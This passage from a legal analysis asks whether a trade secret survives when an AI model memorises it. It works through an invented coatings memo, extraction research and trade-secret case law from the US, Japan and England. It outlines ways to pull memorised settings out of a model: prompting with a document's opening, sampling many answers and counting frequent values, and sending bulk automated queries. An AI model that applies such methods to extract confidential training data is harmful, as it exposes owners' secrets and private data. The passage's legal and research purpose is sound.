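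Secrets are at greater risk when a model is trained on a small collection of documents. The same researchers trained separate models on the emails of individual Enron employees, a few megabytes each, and extracted three of the ten real credit card and social security numbers they looked for. These models were tiny by today's standards, but a company that fine-tunes a model on its own files creates similar conditions.

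### Wording and information

The tests on GPT-2 and ChatGPT checked for copied wording, which may or may not include the secret. Of the 604 memorised samples from GPT-2, 54 were licences, terms of use or copyright notices. A model could likewise reproduce the coatings memo's safety warnings and confidentiality notice but not the settings it contains.

A model might also state a setting correctly in new words, which no test for matching text would detect. Hartmann and colleagues distinguish between memorising verbatim text, facts and ideas, and point out that a model can express the same fact in many different wordings. An output filter that blocks exact copies of training text would also miss a reworded setting.

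Researchers can measure this in software by running the code. *Detecting Functional Memorization in Code Language Models* (2026) gives an example in which two models each completed a short function. Both completions scored 0.17 out of 1 on one measure of text shared with the original, but the code from the model under study fully passed the execution test, while the reference model's code failed it. For the memo, the equivalent test is to check the settings themselves.

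It also matters whether the model has learned the four settings as a combination, because the combination is the secret. Hartmann and colleagues describe a test from privacy research that measures whether a model gives one personal detail a higher probability when the prompt includes other details about the same person. The coatings firm could adapt it by supplying three true settings and measuring whether the fourth becomes more probable. If it does, and an earlier model shows no such effect, the model may have retained the combination. If the fourth setting doesn't become more probable, the model may have learned only that 185°C is a common curing temperature, without linking it to the firm's process.

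Hartmann and colleagues note that a correct answer does not show whether the model remembered it, reasoned it out or guessed it. The difference is important for a claim against the developer but matters less for secrecy, because a competitor with four working settings can use them however the model arrived at them.

### The Amazon report

The best-known story about a model revealing company information dates from ChatGPT's first weeks. According to Business Insider's *Amazon warns employees not to share confidential information with ChatGPT* (2023), an Amazon lawyer told staff on an internal channel that she had "already seen instances where its output closely matches existing material". She asked them not to give ChatGPT confidential information, including code they were working on.

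The exchange is a weak example of memorisation. The article doesn't reproduce any of the outputs or the internal material, so outsiders can't judge how similar they were. The lawyer warned that employees' inputs might train "a further iteration" of ChatGPT, so her concern was about later models. OpenAI had released ChatGPT only in late November 2022, and the exchange took place the following month, so employees' inputs are an unlikely source of the matches she had seen.

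There are more ordinary explanations. Amazon publishes a lot of technical documentation, which probably shares wording with its internal documents. Programmers solving the same problem often write similar code. One employee reported that ChatGPT had correctly answered several of Amazon's interview questions for a coding job, but a model can solve a programming question without having seen Amazon's answer. An earlier public leak is also possible.

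To find out whether the output came from its internal material, Amazon would have had to check whether the matching text was already public and whether other models also produced it. Amazon's lawyer could notice the resemblance because she knew the internal material. A competitor reading the same output would have had no reason to think it came from Amazon.

### What the search would cost

Suppose the invented rival asks the open-weight model for the four settings, and each setting is right in 20% of the answers, independently of the others. That is a generous assumption for a memo that the developer used once. All four are then right in one answer in 625 ($0.2^4$). The rival can't tell which answers are right without running the process, at $2,000 per trial batch. If it tests answers as they come, it will need 625 batches on average, at a cost of about $1.25 million.

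If the rival can check each setting separately, the cost falls sharply, to about $40,000, because it needs an average of only five batches for each setting, or 20 in total. It can do this if getting one setting right, such as the curing temperature, visibly improves the coating even when the others are wrong, but not if the coating fails unless all four are right.

The rival could also generate thousands of answers, which costs very little compared with a trial batch, and count how often each value appears before testing any. If the model gives the true value for each setting in 20% of answers and each wrong value less often, the most common values are the right ones, and the first batch succeeds. If each setting has four wrong values that are all as common as the true one, counting does not identify the true value. The rival then has 625 combinations to try, but only has to test each once.

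The four settings may not be independent, either. A model that has retained the key sentence will tend to get all four right in the same answer. In the extreme case, 20% of answers are completely right and the rest are useless.

| Assumption | Average number of batches | Average cost |
|---|---|---|
| Settings are independent; rival tests answers as they come | 625 | $1.25 million |
| Five equally common values per setting; rival never repeats a combination | 313 | $626,000 |
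| Rival can check each setting separately | 20 | $40,000 |
| All four settings are right together in 20% of answers | 5 | $10,000 |
| The true value is the most common answer for every setting | 1 | $2,000 |

The firm would want to rely on the $1.25 million figure, since a difficult search favours continued secrecy, and an opponent would want to rely on the $2,000 figure. Both start from the same 20%, so the 20% alone doesn't show how hard the settings are to find. An expert would also have to report how often the model gives each wrong value and whether the correct settings tend to appear together. Anyone with the memo and the downloaded weights can measure both.

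Courts that weigh time and expense would also need to know what it would cost to find the settings without the model. If a competent laboratory could work them out with $30,000 of ordinary experiments, even the $40,000 search does not make them cheaper to find. If the firm spent several million dollars finding them, the search is far cheaper, at least for a rival with some reason to ask this model about this process.

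## What courts say when a secret is partly disclosed

A trade secret can be partly disclosed in two ways. Some people may learn all of it, as would happen if a rival downloaded the invented coatings memo from the contractor's server. Courts then consider who has seen the secret or could easily have found it. Alternatively, part of the secret may become public, as would happen if a trade journal printed the curing temperature, which is one of the four settings. Courts then consider whether the rest is still unknown and still valuable.

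The leading decisions are about web pages, court files and patents. Applying them to a model's weights requires an analogy that fits only in some respects.

### Decisions under which posting ends secrecy

The strict approach comes from lawsuits in 1995 over the Church of Scientology's "Advanced Technology" course materials. The Religious Technology Center, which licensed them to local churches, sued critics who had put them online. In an influential early ruling, *Religious Technology Center v. Netcom On-Line Com* (1995), Judge Whyte of the US District Court for the Northern District of California considered the Center's precautions more than adequate. It had used locked cabinets, alarms, electronic sensors attached to the documents and confidentiality agreements. But the defendant, Erlich, said that eight of the documents he posted were already in an internet newsgroup, a public discussion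 forum, where someone else had posted them anonymously.

Judge Whyte refused a trade secret injunction, although he thought the anonymous posters had probably obtained the documents improperly. He reasoned that more than 25 million people could have read the newsgroup, and that anyone who wanted to use the materials to compete with the Church was likely to look there. He cited no evidence that a competitor had looked there, and newsgroup postings stayed up for only a limited time.

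Prosecutors have read the case broadly. The US Department of Justice's *18 U.S.C. § 1831 Element Three*, an archived page from a manual for prosecutors, cites it for the point that an anonymous posting can end secrecy "even for a very limited time". That is a fair reading, but Whyte also wrote that a temporary newsgroup posting was not yet equivalent to publication in a major newspaper. His conclusion depended on where competitors would look, and few coatings chemists would look on a contractor's file server.

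Judge Brinkema (1995), in *Religious Technology Center v. Lerma*, took a stricter view two months later. A former Scientologist, Steven Fishman, had attached 69 pages of the materials to an affidavit in a California lawsuit, and the court file was open to the public for 28 months. Church members signed the file out and held it all day at the courthouse so nobody else could read it. Arnaldo Lerma, another former member, got a copy and posted it online on 31 July and 1 August 1995. The *Washington Post* then got its own copy from the court clerk and quoted 46 words of it. The Center sued the newspaper.

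Brinkema held that the documents had stopped being trade secrets before the *Post* acquired them. The open court file counted against the Center, but she gave more weight to the documents' ten days or so online before she ordered Lerma to stop. During that time they were "potentially available" to millions of people. She considered a secret posted on the internet to be effectively in the public domain, and she did not ask how many people had read it. She also held that the *Post* had done nothing improper, so it would have won even if the documents had still been secret.

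The two judges disagreed about the court file. Brinkema thought it enough that the public could have read it, but Whyte wanted evidence that information had spread from a paper file that anyone could read but few did. A judge had sealed the file by the time Whyte ruled, and he would not assume that its contents had become generally known. He reasoned that otherwise any document filed without a sealing order, even briefly, would lose protection before a court could decide whether to seal it. He relied on *Gates Rubber v. Bando* (1993), in which information disclosed at a hearing stayed secret because its owner had acted to seal the record.

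Courts have split in a similar way over documents filed with the US Copyright Office, which the public may inspect. According to the US Department of Justice's manual for prosecutors, *Theft of Commercial Trade Secrets*, an ordinary filing there can destroy a secret. But in *Compuware v. Serena* (1999), a federal court in Michigan held that unredacted material could remain secret after filing, because the owner had taken other precautions and there was no evidence that anyone outside its business knew the information.

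### Decisions that look at how far the secret spread

Owners whose secrets have leaked usually prefer to cite the California Court of Appeal's decision in *DVD Copy Control Association v. Bunner* (2004). The film industry scrambled DVDs with a system called CSS, which it licensed to makers of DVD players on condition that they keep it confidential. On 6 October 1999, a program called DeCSS that could unscramble the discs appeared online. It contained the CSS technology and one licensee's master key. By late December, the association that licensed CSS had found at least 118 web pages, in 11 US states and 11 countries, that displayed the program or linked to it. The industry's lawyers had sent 66 letters demanding its removal, and about 25 sites had come down. When the association sued, protesters handed out the code on diskettes at the courthouse and printed parts of it on T-shirts.

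Andrew Bunner was one of the people who posted DeCSS. A trial court ordered him to stop, partly because it thought a rule that posting ends secrecy would encourage thieves to post what they stole as quickly and widely as possible. The appeal court agreed that posting does not automatically end secrecy, and said that a secret can survive if its publication is "sufficiently obscure or transient or otherwise limited" that potential competitors do not generally learn of it. But it reversed the order because programmers around the world had been waiting for a program like DeCSS, news sites had told readers where to get it, and hundreds of sites carried it by the time the association sued.

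The appeal court answered the trial court's concern about thieves by pointing out that, in a well-publicised case, almost everyone who hears the information also hears that someone obtained it improperly. If that knowledge were enough for liability, members of the public could be liable for repeating what everybody already knew. Whether the person who first leaked a secret stays liable is a separate question that belongs under remedies.

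*Bunner* therefore helps owners less than the sentence they quote from it suggests. The association lost, so the court never had to decide how obscure a posting must be to preserve secrecy. The court also reviewed the evidence unusually strictly because the injunction restricted speech, and it stressed that it was not finally ruling on whether CSS was still a trade secret.

The California Court of Appeal reasoned that if the technology was already public when Bunner posted it, he had not disclosed a secret. It also reasoned that if the technology became public later, an order against further disclosure would protect nothing, even if his posting had been wrongful. For the invented memo, a court might likewise ask whether the settings were secret when the developer released the model, and whether they were still secret when the firm asked for an injunction.

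In *United States of America v. Genovese*, Judge Pauley (2005) ruled more favourably to the owner, but at an early stage of a criminal case. Parts of the source code for two versions of Microsoft Windows had appeared on the internet in February 2004. William Genovese announced on his website that he had a copy, and sold access for $20 to an investigator working for Microsoft. An undercover agent bought the code in July, and prosecutors charged Genovese with selling a trade secret. He asked the judge to dismiss the charge, arguing that the statute was too vague to apply to him because he had found the code online and could not have known that it was still secret.

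Pauley refused, writing that a secret keeps its protection even if someone "temporarily, accidentally or illicitly" releases it to the public, provided it does not become generally known or readily ascertainable. Ending protection after every release would remove the word "generally" from the statute. He relied on an advertisement in which Genovese described the code as "jacked" and said readers could find it elsewhere if they looked hard.

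On a motion to dismiss, a judge has to accept the prosecution's allegations as true, so Pauley made no finding about how many people had downloaded the code, how long it had stayed online or whether it was still secret. His ruling establishes that a leak onto the internet does not automatically defeat a prosecution, but it gives little guidance on how much exposure would end secrecy. The evidence that the code was scarce was also weak, because it came from a seller who accepted $20 for the code and wanted buyers to think it was hard to find.

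*Syncsort v. Innovative Routines*, a civil case in New Jersey, is usually grouped with *Genovese*. Syncsort accused a rival of taking trade secrets to make software that translated the programming language of Syncsort's product. A judge let the claim proceed (Allison, 2008, *Judge OKs Trade Secret Claim In UNIX Software Suit*), and in August 2011 the court permanently barred the rival from marketing the software (Vanderford, 2011, *IRI Barred From Marketing Software In Syncsort Fight*). The injunction fits the view that limited exposure need not end secrecy, but does not prove it. The court in *Bunner* noted that a judge may also grant an injunction after a secret has become public, to take away a head start that the defendant gained unfairly.

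The owner lost all of these civil cases except *Syncsort*, including the one with the more lenient test. The judges differed mainly in how they dealt with a lack of direct evidence about who had read the leaked text. Brinkema treated availability as enough to end protection. Whyte inferred from the newsgroup's audience that competitors would see the documents. The California Court of Appeal looked for evidence that the text had actually spread and found a lot of it. If only a crawler had visited the contractor's server, the invented memo would lose its protection under Brinkema's reasoning but probably keep it under the other two approaches.

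Later American practice is closer to those two. The Ninth Circuit's commentary on its jury instruction notes that prosecutors need not prove that a secret was never disclosed, so a single disclosure to the wrong person is not an automatic defence. They still have to prove that the secret was not generally known.

### Limited publication in Japan and England

METI also takes the view that publication alone does not necessarily end secrecy. It says a leak onto the dark web does not immediately do so, referring to sites that people cannot reach by ordinary methods or find with a search engine. It takes a similar view of obscure foreign publications, which is more relevant to a model. Secrecy ends if someone goes to the expense of obtaining such a publication and then publishes the information in Japan. METI thus accepts that a permanent, lawful source can exist for years without ending secrecy,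 as long as nobody has used it to inform the trade.

English courts reach a similar position through the law of confidence. In the *Spycatcher* case over a former intelligence officer's memoirs, Lord Goff said in 1988 that information enters the public domain when it is so generally accessible that, in all the circumstances, it can no longer be regarded as confidential. The High Court applied this approach in 2009 when Barclays tried to keep leaked tax documents out of the *Guardian*. Copies had appeared online, but the judge held that this limited and partial circulation had not ended their confidentiality, and kept the injunction in place. Since 2018 British regulations have also used the EU's definition of a trade secret, which refers to the circles that normally deal with the information.

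"Generally accessible" is less favourable to the coatings firm than "generally known", because a court could decide that the settings were accessible to anyone with a copy of the model even if no competitor had yet looked for them. The firm would reply that Lord Goff's test depends on all the circumstances, including how hard it is to extract the settings from the model.

### When only part of the secret is public

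A combination can be secret even when its parts are not, as the TRIPS and EU wording on "precise configuration and assembly" allows. Every coatings chemist may know that manufacturers cure at 185°C, and may know a common value for each of the other three settings, without knowing that these four values work together.

Under the Ninth Circuit instruction, a compilation of public information can qualify as a trade secret if someone has put it together "in a novel way". Other American courts have required that the combination be useful in itself. In *Rivendell Forest Products v. Georgia-Pacific* (1994), the Tenth Circuit described a protectable combination as an "effective, successful and valuable integration" of public elements. The US Department of Justice manual cites *Metallurgical Industries v. Fourtek* (1986), in which a company had modified a well-known process for recovering zinc. The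 technologies involved were also public, but the details of the modifications were not, and the modified process could be a trade secret.

A recent decision extends the idea to data. In *Apollo Information Systems v. St. John*, as described by WilmerHale, a cybersecurity company accused two former employees of using its platform to build competing products. In September 2026, a court in California held that the company's system for collecting, analysing and using data from public and commercial sources could plausibly be a trade secret. This allowed the claim to proceed but did not decide whether the system was a trade secret.

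METI explains that public fragments may not reveal the whole secret, because someone who gathers them will often find others that contradict them. Knowing which ones to use can be valuable in itself. The ministry would consider how easy the fragments are to combine and how much time and money it takes to obtain them. This reasoning fits the invented case well, because a model trained on a large technical literature could give dozens of plausible curing temperatures. METI's guidelines also list reaction temperatures, reaction times, trace ingredients and mixing ratios as common trade secrets in the chemical industry, so the invented memo is a fairly ordinary example.

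### Patents, manuals and newspaper articles

Patents are the clearest case of partial disclosure because the owner deliberately publishes part of what it knows. Whatever a patent or published application reveals is no longer secret. But according to the US Department of Justice, a later refinement can be a trade secret if others could not reasonably work it out from the patent, as a court held in *United States v. Hsu* (1999). If the invented firm had a patent that disclosed curing the coating between 150°C and 200°C, a better temperature it discovered later could still be secret.

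Manuals are a harder case because much of their content may be available elsewhere. *Not the Cadillac of Trade Secrets but Still Deserving of Protection*, a note by the law firm Sunstein, describes a dispute between Rolls-Royce and AvidAir over a technical manual. Rolls-Royce had marked the manual as proprietary and given it only to companies that signed confidentiality agreements, but one of them leaked it to AvidAir. AvidAir argued that it could have compiled the information from public sources. The court said that AvidAir's preference for taking the manual undermined this argument. It also said that trusting a company that breaks its promise does not necessarily make the owner's precautions inadequate.

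The court's point about trust helps the coatings firm, whose contractor also broke a promise. Its point about copying is weaker, because although AvidAir's choice shows that copying the manual was cheaper than compiling the information, even a small saving would have been a reason to copy it.

In *Netcom*, Whyte considered newspaper and magazine articles that described parts of the Scientology materials. Anyone could use what the articles had revealed. But Erlich had posted all or nearly all of some sections, far more than the press had printed. The value of the materials arguably depended on having the complete courses, so publishing isolated fragments would not necessarily destroy it.

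Whyte could not decide the point, because the Center had claimed the entire works as its secret without explaining what in them was secret. The coatings firm would make the same mistake if it claimed the whole memo as its secret. A court could not tell whether a model that reproduced the memo's safety warnings had revealed anything important. If the firm claims the four settings together as the secret, neither the warnings nor a competitor's knowledge of one setting alone matters.

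A precise definition also makes it harder for the firm to change its claim later. Without one, an owner could respond to every leak by saying that the real secret was the combination of whatever had not leaked. The firm's best protection against the accusation that it redefined its secret this way is a document from before the leak, which may be the invented memo, that describes the four settings as working together.

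Information that people can readily assemble from public sources is not a trade secret, but Graves (2025) argues in *What Is Ready Ascertainability?* that American courts often overlook this other limit on combination secrets in cases about complex technology. New Jersey's customer-list cases suggest a similar problem in a simpler field. According to Chambers, courts there have protected lists of publicly available information and recently rejected arguments that competitors could easily recreate them. Some of those lists may have taken real work to compile, but a court that doesn't ask how easily a combination can be assembled will protect some that any competitor could quickly put together.

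Disclosing part of a secret does not free others to take the rest. The US Department of Justice manual cites *Mangren v. National Chemical* (1996) for the rule that taking only part of a secret can be misappropriation if that part is itself secret. If one of the four settings became public, a rival who stole the other three from the firm could not defend itself by arguing that the secret was incomplete.

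### A memorised text and an obscure web page

A text in a model's weights resembles a web page that no search engine lists. Both are open to the public in principle, but almost nobody can find them. A user may need the memo's actual opening to get the rest out of the model, just as a visitor needs the address to reach the page.

The comparison also favours the firm because a visitor who finds the page sees the true text, whereas someone who questions the model sees an answer that may be false. If 25 million people could open a newsgroup posting, all of them could read the document, but 25 million people who download a model have a file of numbers. An opponent who counted downloads would therefore greatly overstate how many people had access to the secret.

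But nobody can list what a model has retained. The firm can ask a search engine to remove a page, and the contractor can look through the server and delete every copy. A model's weights have no index, so even the developer can only test for particular texts. The firm would have to test every model that might have been trained on the memo.

A model may also give the information to someone who was not looking for the firm's memo. A coatings chemist who asks a model a general question about curing temperatures could receive one of the settings without knowing where it came from. Asking that question would not lead the chemist to an unlisted page. A popular model is therefore less like METI's dark web, which by definition people cannot reach by ordinary methods.

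Evidence of who has seen the text is also harder to find when the text is in a model. Cundiff writes in the law journal *IDEA* that forensic analysis can often show whether and when someone accessed or copied a digital file. The contractor's server may have a log of every download, but someone who runs an open-weight model on a private computer leaves no record with the developer or the firm. A download count, if one exists, does not show whether anyone asked the model about coatings. The provider of a hosted model may have deleted its users' questions, and if it kept them, it has good reasons to resist handing them over.

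The approach in *Bunner* is difficult to apply to an open-weight model. In *Bunner*, the court could count web pages and read news reports about DeCSS, but here neither side may be able to show how many competitors have extracted the settings. A court that requires evidence of spread might find none even if several rivals have the secret. If the court instead treats availability as enough, it might rule that a secret is lost even though nobody has read it.

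Finally, nobody can take back a model's weights once strangers have downloaded them. Whyte protected documents in a court file partly because a judge could still seal the file, and Pauley referred to temporary releases. A judge cannot seal the copies that strangers keep, and the release of those copies is not temporary. Better extraction methods may also make them easier to search.

A permanent disclosure does not necessarily destroy secrecy. The test in *Bunner* is whether publication was obscure or transient or otherwise limited, and "or" suggests that a permanent source can qualify if it is obscure enough. METI's treatment of foreign publications supports the same conclusion, since a book in a foreign library is also permanent. Judge Brinkema did rely on the fact that a posted document cannot be taken back. But the people who had downloaded Lerma's documents could read them immediately,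 whereas those who downloaded the model may have nothing they can read.

The unread filing in *Compuware* may be a closer comparison to the model than a web page is. The public had a right to inspect the filing, it was meant to last, and there was no evidence that anyone outside the company had learned its contents. But a person who asked to inspect it would have found the secret. The settings are harder to find in the model than they would be in such a filing if attempts to extract them usually fail, but easier if the model reveals them in response to simple questions.

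### The invented memo with one setting extracted

Before arguing about the model, the firm has to address the nine days the file was on the server. An opponent would cite *Lerma*, where the documents had been online for little more than ten days. The slightly shorter exposure will not help the firm much, but the difference in audience should. Lerma published documents that were already the subject of a public controversy, while the hypothetical contractor left a file where no competitor had reason to look. If the server's log shows only a crawler, the firm can argue that the exposure was obscure and transient. The firm is also in a better position than an owner whose own website contained the secret, as was alleged in *Arkeyo v. Cummins Allison* (2017).

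Suppose the open-weight model reliably outputs the firm's curing temperature, 185°C, but not the other three settings. If the firm had claimed the temperature as a separate secret, that claim would be hard to defend. Its claim to the combination would probably survive, because a competitor would know only one of the four settings. The firm's case is stronger if 185°C is a common temperature in the trade, since the output then reveals almost nothing specific to the firm's process.

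The combination is still worth less than before. Suppose a chemist would seriously consider 20 values for each setting, and the coating fails unless all four settings are right. A rival who knows which settings are true tries the remaining combinations in random order, without repeats, at the earlier figure of $2,000 a batch.

| Settings the rival knows | Combinations left | Average number of batches | Average cost |
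|---|---|---|---|
| None | 160,000 | 80,000 | $160 million |
| One | 8,000 | 4,000 | $8 million |
| Two | 400 | 200 | $400,000 |
| Three | 20 | 10.5 | $21,000 |

The dollar figures are far too high, because a real laboratory would learn from its failures and search much more efficiently. The pattern is more reliable. Each setting that becomes public makes the search 20 times smaller, and once three are public the fourth offers little protection. If a competitor could find the last setting in two weeks, the firm should not expect a court to treat the disclosure of the other three as merely partial. A developer also should not be able to describe the loss of one setting as a quarter of the secret when a search for the rest would still be prohibitively expensive.

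### The invented memo with all four settings extracted

If the model produces all four settings, the result depends on who obtained them and in what form. If the firm's own expert, bound by a confidentiality agreement, extracts them by prompting the model with the memo's actual opening, no outsider has learned the settings, and a rival without the memo might still fail to extract them.

If one rival extracts all the settings, verifies them in its laboratory and tells nobody, the information may still count as not publicly known in Japan, on METI's view. An American court could also find that the settings are not generally known in the trade, and the rival would have a commercial reason to keep them quiet. The firm might then still be able to enforce its secret against others, even if it had no claim against the rival.

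Suppose instead that a hobbyist extracts the settings and posts them on a forum that coatings chemists read. *Netcom* would then apply almost directly, because potential competitors are likely to look there. Under *Bunner*, the firm might still have a secret if the post disappeared within hours and few people saw it. If other sites copied the post, the secret would probably be lost under every approach, no matter how hard the settings had been to extract.

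The combination could also remain protected if the model gives the four values in different answers and nothing connects them to a single process. That argument fails if one answer lists all four values and identifies the process.

These precedents are hardest to apply when a model gives the four settings, correctly and together, to anyone who asks an ordinary question about this kind of coating, but no competitor has yet asked. Under Brinkema's reasoning the secret is gone, though under *Bunner* the firm could argue that nobody in the trade knows it. But the California statute that the court applied in *Bunner* refers only to whether information is generally known. The federal definition also requires that competitors could not readily ascertain it by proper means, and a secret can fail that test before anyone has learned it. Courts have interpreted "readily" mostly in disputes over reverse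 engineering, where the secret is inside a product that anyone can buy.

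## What courts say when a secret can be worked out from a product or database

A company that lawfully obtains a rival's product may take it apart to learn how it works. Trade secret law treats this practice, called reverse engineering, as a proper means of discovering a secret. In 1974 the US Supreme Court grouped it with independent invention and accidental disclosure, in a passage the Eleventh Circuit repeated in *Compulife v. Newman* (2020).

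A buyer who works out a secret by examining the product is not liable, however easy or hard the work was. But the difficulty affects whether the owner can enforce the secret against anyone else. If any competitor could find the secret in the product quickly and cheaply, it is readily ascertainable, and under the federal definition the owner has no trade secret to enforce, even against a thief. If the work takes real skill and time, the product can be sold for years without ending secrecy. Both rules matter to the hypothetical coatings firm because a competitor that questions a model about coatings may argue that it is only examining a product.

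### How difficult the analysis must be

METI, Japan's economy ministry, takes the same approach. If anyone could extract a secret from a product by a very simple analysis, it treats selling the product as equivalent to publishing the secret. If the analysis needs special techniques and considerable time, selling the product does not end secrecy.

METI cites one case on each side. In July 2016 the Osaka District Court refused to protect the types and proportions of metals in an alloy, because the claimant's products were on the market and a competitor could have learned both from a generally available composition analysis at no excessive cost. In April 2021 the Nagoya High Court upheld the secrecy of information about a paint. A competitor would have needed a paint manufacturer's expertise and help from the makers of the raw materials to get the information from the product, and it would still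 have taken some time. The Osaka case was a civil suit and the Nagoya case a criminal appeal, but METI considers the requirements for a trade secret to be the same in both.

The Nagoya ruling looks better for the coatings firm, whose secret is a process. A laboratory can probably find out what a cured coating contains more easily than how hot the oven was. But if ordinary tests on a coated panel revealed all four settings, the firm would have no secret, whatever the model had retained. A developer should have the product tested before arguing about what the model retained.

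An American criminal case shows that some information can be easy to work out from a product while other information from the same product is difficult. Matthew Lange had worked as a drafter for RAPCO, which makes replacement aircraft parts. The company buys original parts, takes them apart and measures them, then experiments with materials until its own version performs as well. For a brake assembly, it also ran 100 destructive tests of prototypes against a spinning 60-ton wheel. Developing a complex part took a year or two, and the wheel tests alone could cost $75,000. Lange stole the resulting data and offered it online for $100,000. He argued that the data could not be secret because anyone could buy the same part and do what RAPCO had done.

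In *United States of America v. Matthew R. Lange*, Judge Easterbrook (2002) upheld Lange's conviction. He accepted that measurements anyone could take with calipers would not be trade secrets if the parts were easy to dismantle. But Lange had offered the finished specifications, the metallurgical details and the test results, which rivals could get only by paying for similar work.

A competitor that reads four settings in a model's answer still has to find out whether they work, so what it has is closer to the caliper measurements than to RAPCO's full file. How much this helps the firm depends on how many trial batches the competitor needs to check the settings, which ranged from one to several hundred in the invented search.

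Easterbrook also considered whose abilities count. The statute then referred to "the public", and the prosecutor argued that ordinary people can't reverse engineer a brake. Easterbrook doubted that this was the right comparison, because most people don't know Avogadro's number (the number of molecules in a mole) either, and nobody could call that a trade secret. He suggested reading the phrase as "the economically relevant public", meaning those whose ignorance gives the information its value, but did not have to decide the question. Judge Ripple agreed with the result but thought it imprudent to raise the issue. The 2016 amendment adopted much the same idea. A court would therefore ask what other coatings manufacturers could extract from the model, and some of them may employ people skilled at extraction.

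### Encrypted information in a product anyone can buy

An English judge gave much less weight to how hard the secret was to work out. Mars made the Cashflow, a mechanism that recognises coins, and encrypted the data inside it, partly because it wanted only itself and its approved agents to update the machines for new coins. Teknowledge, a small company, worked out how to read and rewrite the data, which nobody else had managed.

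In *Mars UK Ltd v Teknowledge Ltd*, Mr Justice Jacob (1999) rejected Mars's claim for breach of confidence. He reasoned that anyone could buy Mars's Cashflow machine, and anyone with the skill to decrypt it had access to the information. It was "neither here nor there" that few people had that skill. A buyer would learn from the encryption only that Mars did not want him to look. Jacob did not think even an express notice would override the buyer's right to find out how his machine worked. Mars still won on copyright and database rights, because Teknowledge had conceded infringement unless it had a right-to-repair defence, and Jacob held that it did not.

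On this reasoning, the Nagoya paint might not have been confidential, since a buyer with the right expertise could have analysed it. But Jacob added that someone who stole the information directly from Mars, and so avoided the work of decrypting it, would still be liable. The EU definition that Britain adopted in 2018 depends on whether information is "readily accessible", so an English court might now give more weight than Jacob did to how hard the information is to extract.

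If a court treated an open-weight model like Mars's Cashflow, anyone who downloaded it could try to extract the settings, and the firm could not rely on the attempt being unlikely to succeed. But Mars had put its own data into its own product and sold it, and the coatings firm did neither.

The High Court dealt with a closer case in 2013. Academics had found weaknesses in Megamos Crypto, a system that Volkswagen and other manufacturers used to stop thieves from starting cars. The algorithm was secret, but the researchers had recovered it from Tango Programmer, a program that a Bulgarian company called Scorpio sold for €1,000. They could instead have paid a laboratory about €50,000 to slice open the chip and examine it. They planned to publish the algorithm at a conference that August, and Volkswagen sued to stop them.

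Mr Justice Birss decided the case assuming that *Mars* was right. *Volkswagen Aktiengesellschaft v Garcia* (2013), a motor law blog's account of the ruling, reports that he relied on the program's "murky" origins and on the researchers' failure to check whether Scorpio had obtained the algorithm by legitimate reverse engineering. He thought the claimants would probably succeed at trial, and ordered the researchers to remove the algorithm from their paper. According to Communications of the ACM, he weighed the value of academic free speech against "the security of millions of Volkswagen cars". The Dutch law firm SOLV notes that the paper came out almost two years after the conference.

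The order was interim, so it did not finally establish how Scorpio had obtained the algorithm. The risk of car theft also gave the judge a reason for caution that would not arise in a dispute about coatings. But the case shows that lawfully buying a product may not be enough if the secret inside it came from somebody else.

### Taking public answers in bulk

In other cases the secret is a database behind a service that answers questions. Compulife sells software that compares life insurance prices using an encrypted database of rates. The company updates the database monthly and often obtains the rates before their public release. Anyone could get an unlimited number of individual quotes from Compulife's website. Competitors hired a hacker whose bot collected between 3 million and 43.5 million quotes, which the competitors then used on their own websites.

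The first trial judge reasoned that taking public quotes could not be misappropriation. The Eleventh Circuit disagreed in 2020, reasoning that taking enough of them must at some point amount to taking the database, or the law's protection of compilations would mean nothing. It said Compulife had implicitly allowed everyone to collect as many quotes as a human could, but a bot can collect far more. The court compared the case with *duPont v. Christopher* (1970), in which photographers took pictures of DuPont's methanol plant from a plane. They had broken no aviation rule and owed DuPont no duty, but the court in that case still considered their method improper. The Eleventh Circuit sent Compulife's case back without deciding whether using the bot was also improper.

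After a second trial, Compulife won about $184,000 in compensation and twice that in punitive damages. In *Compulife Software, Inc. v. Newman*, Judge Brasher (2024) upheld the award but put more weight on deception. He wrote that scraping, the automated copying of web content, "may be perfectly legitimate", but these defendants had copied the exact order of Compulife's code so that its system would answer their requests. Although nobody knew what share of the database they had taken, Brasher thought Compulife's falling sales and the quotes on the defendants' site supported the finding that they had taken enough to compete.

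Lawyers noticed how widely this could apply. McCarthy (2020), in *A Closer Look at a Troubling Anti-Scraping Ruling from Spring*, described the first decision as the only one from a federal appeals court in more than five years to expand liability for scrapers. Proskauer's *Court Rules that Scraping of Public Data by Competitor Constitutes Trade Secret* emphasises how much was taken and that nobody could feasibly have collected it without a bot. In December 2024 one of the defendants asked the Supreme Court to review the case. His lawyers' *Petition for a Writ of Certiorari* (Diaz, Colomar Garcia and colleagues, 2024) centres its question on conduct that is not unlawful under the federal act.

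The federal act exempts reverse engineering and "any other lawful means of acquisition" from its definition of improper means, but Florida's definition has no such exemption. In *Compulife* (2020), the Eleventh Circuit noted the difference but analysed only the Florida claim, because the parties seemed to agree that the two laws worked the same way. The defendants also never argued that they had reverse engineered anything. The case therefore does not decide whether reverse engineering is a defence, which is probably the first one that someone accused of extracting a secret by questioning a model would raise.

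### Thousands of questions to a hosted model

Suppose the hypothetical rival sends thousands of automated questions about coatings to a hosted version of the model. The firm would cite *Compulife*, but the secret there was a huge database. Each quote was a small, accurate piece of it, so the competitors needed millions of quotes. The firm's secret is only four settings, so one answer could contain all of it, and the rival's other questions would be failed attempts or checks.

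The result of the Eleventh Circuit's comparison with what a human could collect therefore depends on how well the model has memorised the material. In the earlier calculations for reproducing 50 tokens of the memo, a well-memorised passage took about 580 attempts and a poorly memorised one about 210,000. A person who asked one question a minute for eight hours a day would need just over a day for the first and about 437 working days for the second. Only the second is clearly work for a bot. If the model has memorised the settings well, the firm could lose on both points, because the rival's method looks more ordinary and the settings are easier to ascertain.

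Deception would support the firm's claim better than the number of questions a rival asked. The statute lists misrepresentation as an improper means, so a rival that lied about its identity to get access, or used false accounts to get round a limit, would be using improper means even if it asked few questions. The Eleventh Circuit thought that collecting quotes by hand was unlikely ever to be improper. A chemist who types a question about curing temperatures into a chatbot is in much the same position.

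A provider's terms of use may forbid automated questions or attempts to extract training data, but breaking them does not necessarily make the method improper. The statutory list of improper means includes breach of a duty "to maintain secrecy", and a promise not to use a bot is a different kind of promise. The coatings firm is not a party to the terms, so normally only the provider could sue for the breach. The firm could still use the terms as evidence that the rival knew the provider did not allow what it was doing. A lack of restrictions would not clear the rival, however. In *Physicians Interactive v. Lathian* (2003), which the Eleventh Circuit considered the closest precedent, a court held that using a bot to hack a public website was improper even though the site had no usage restriction.

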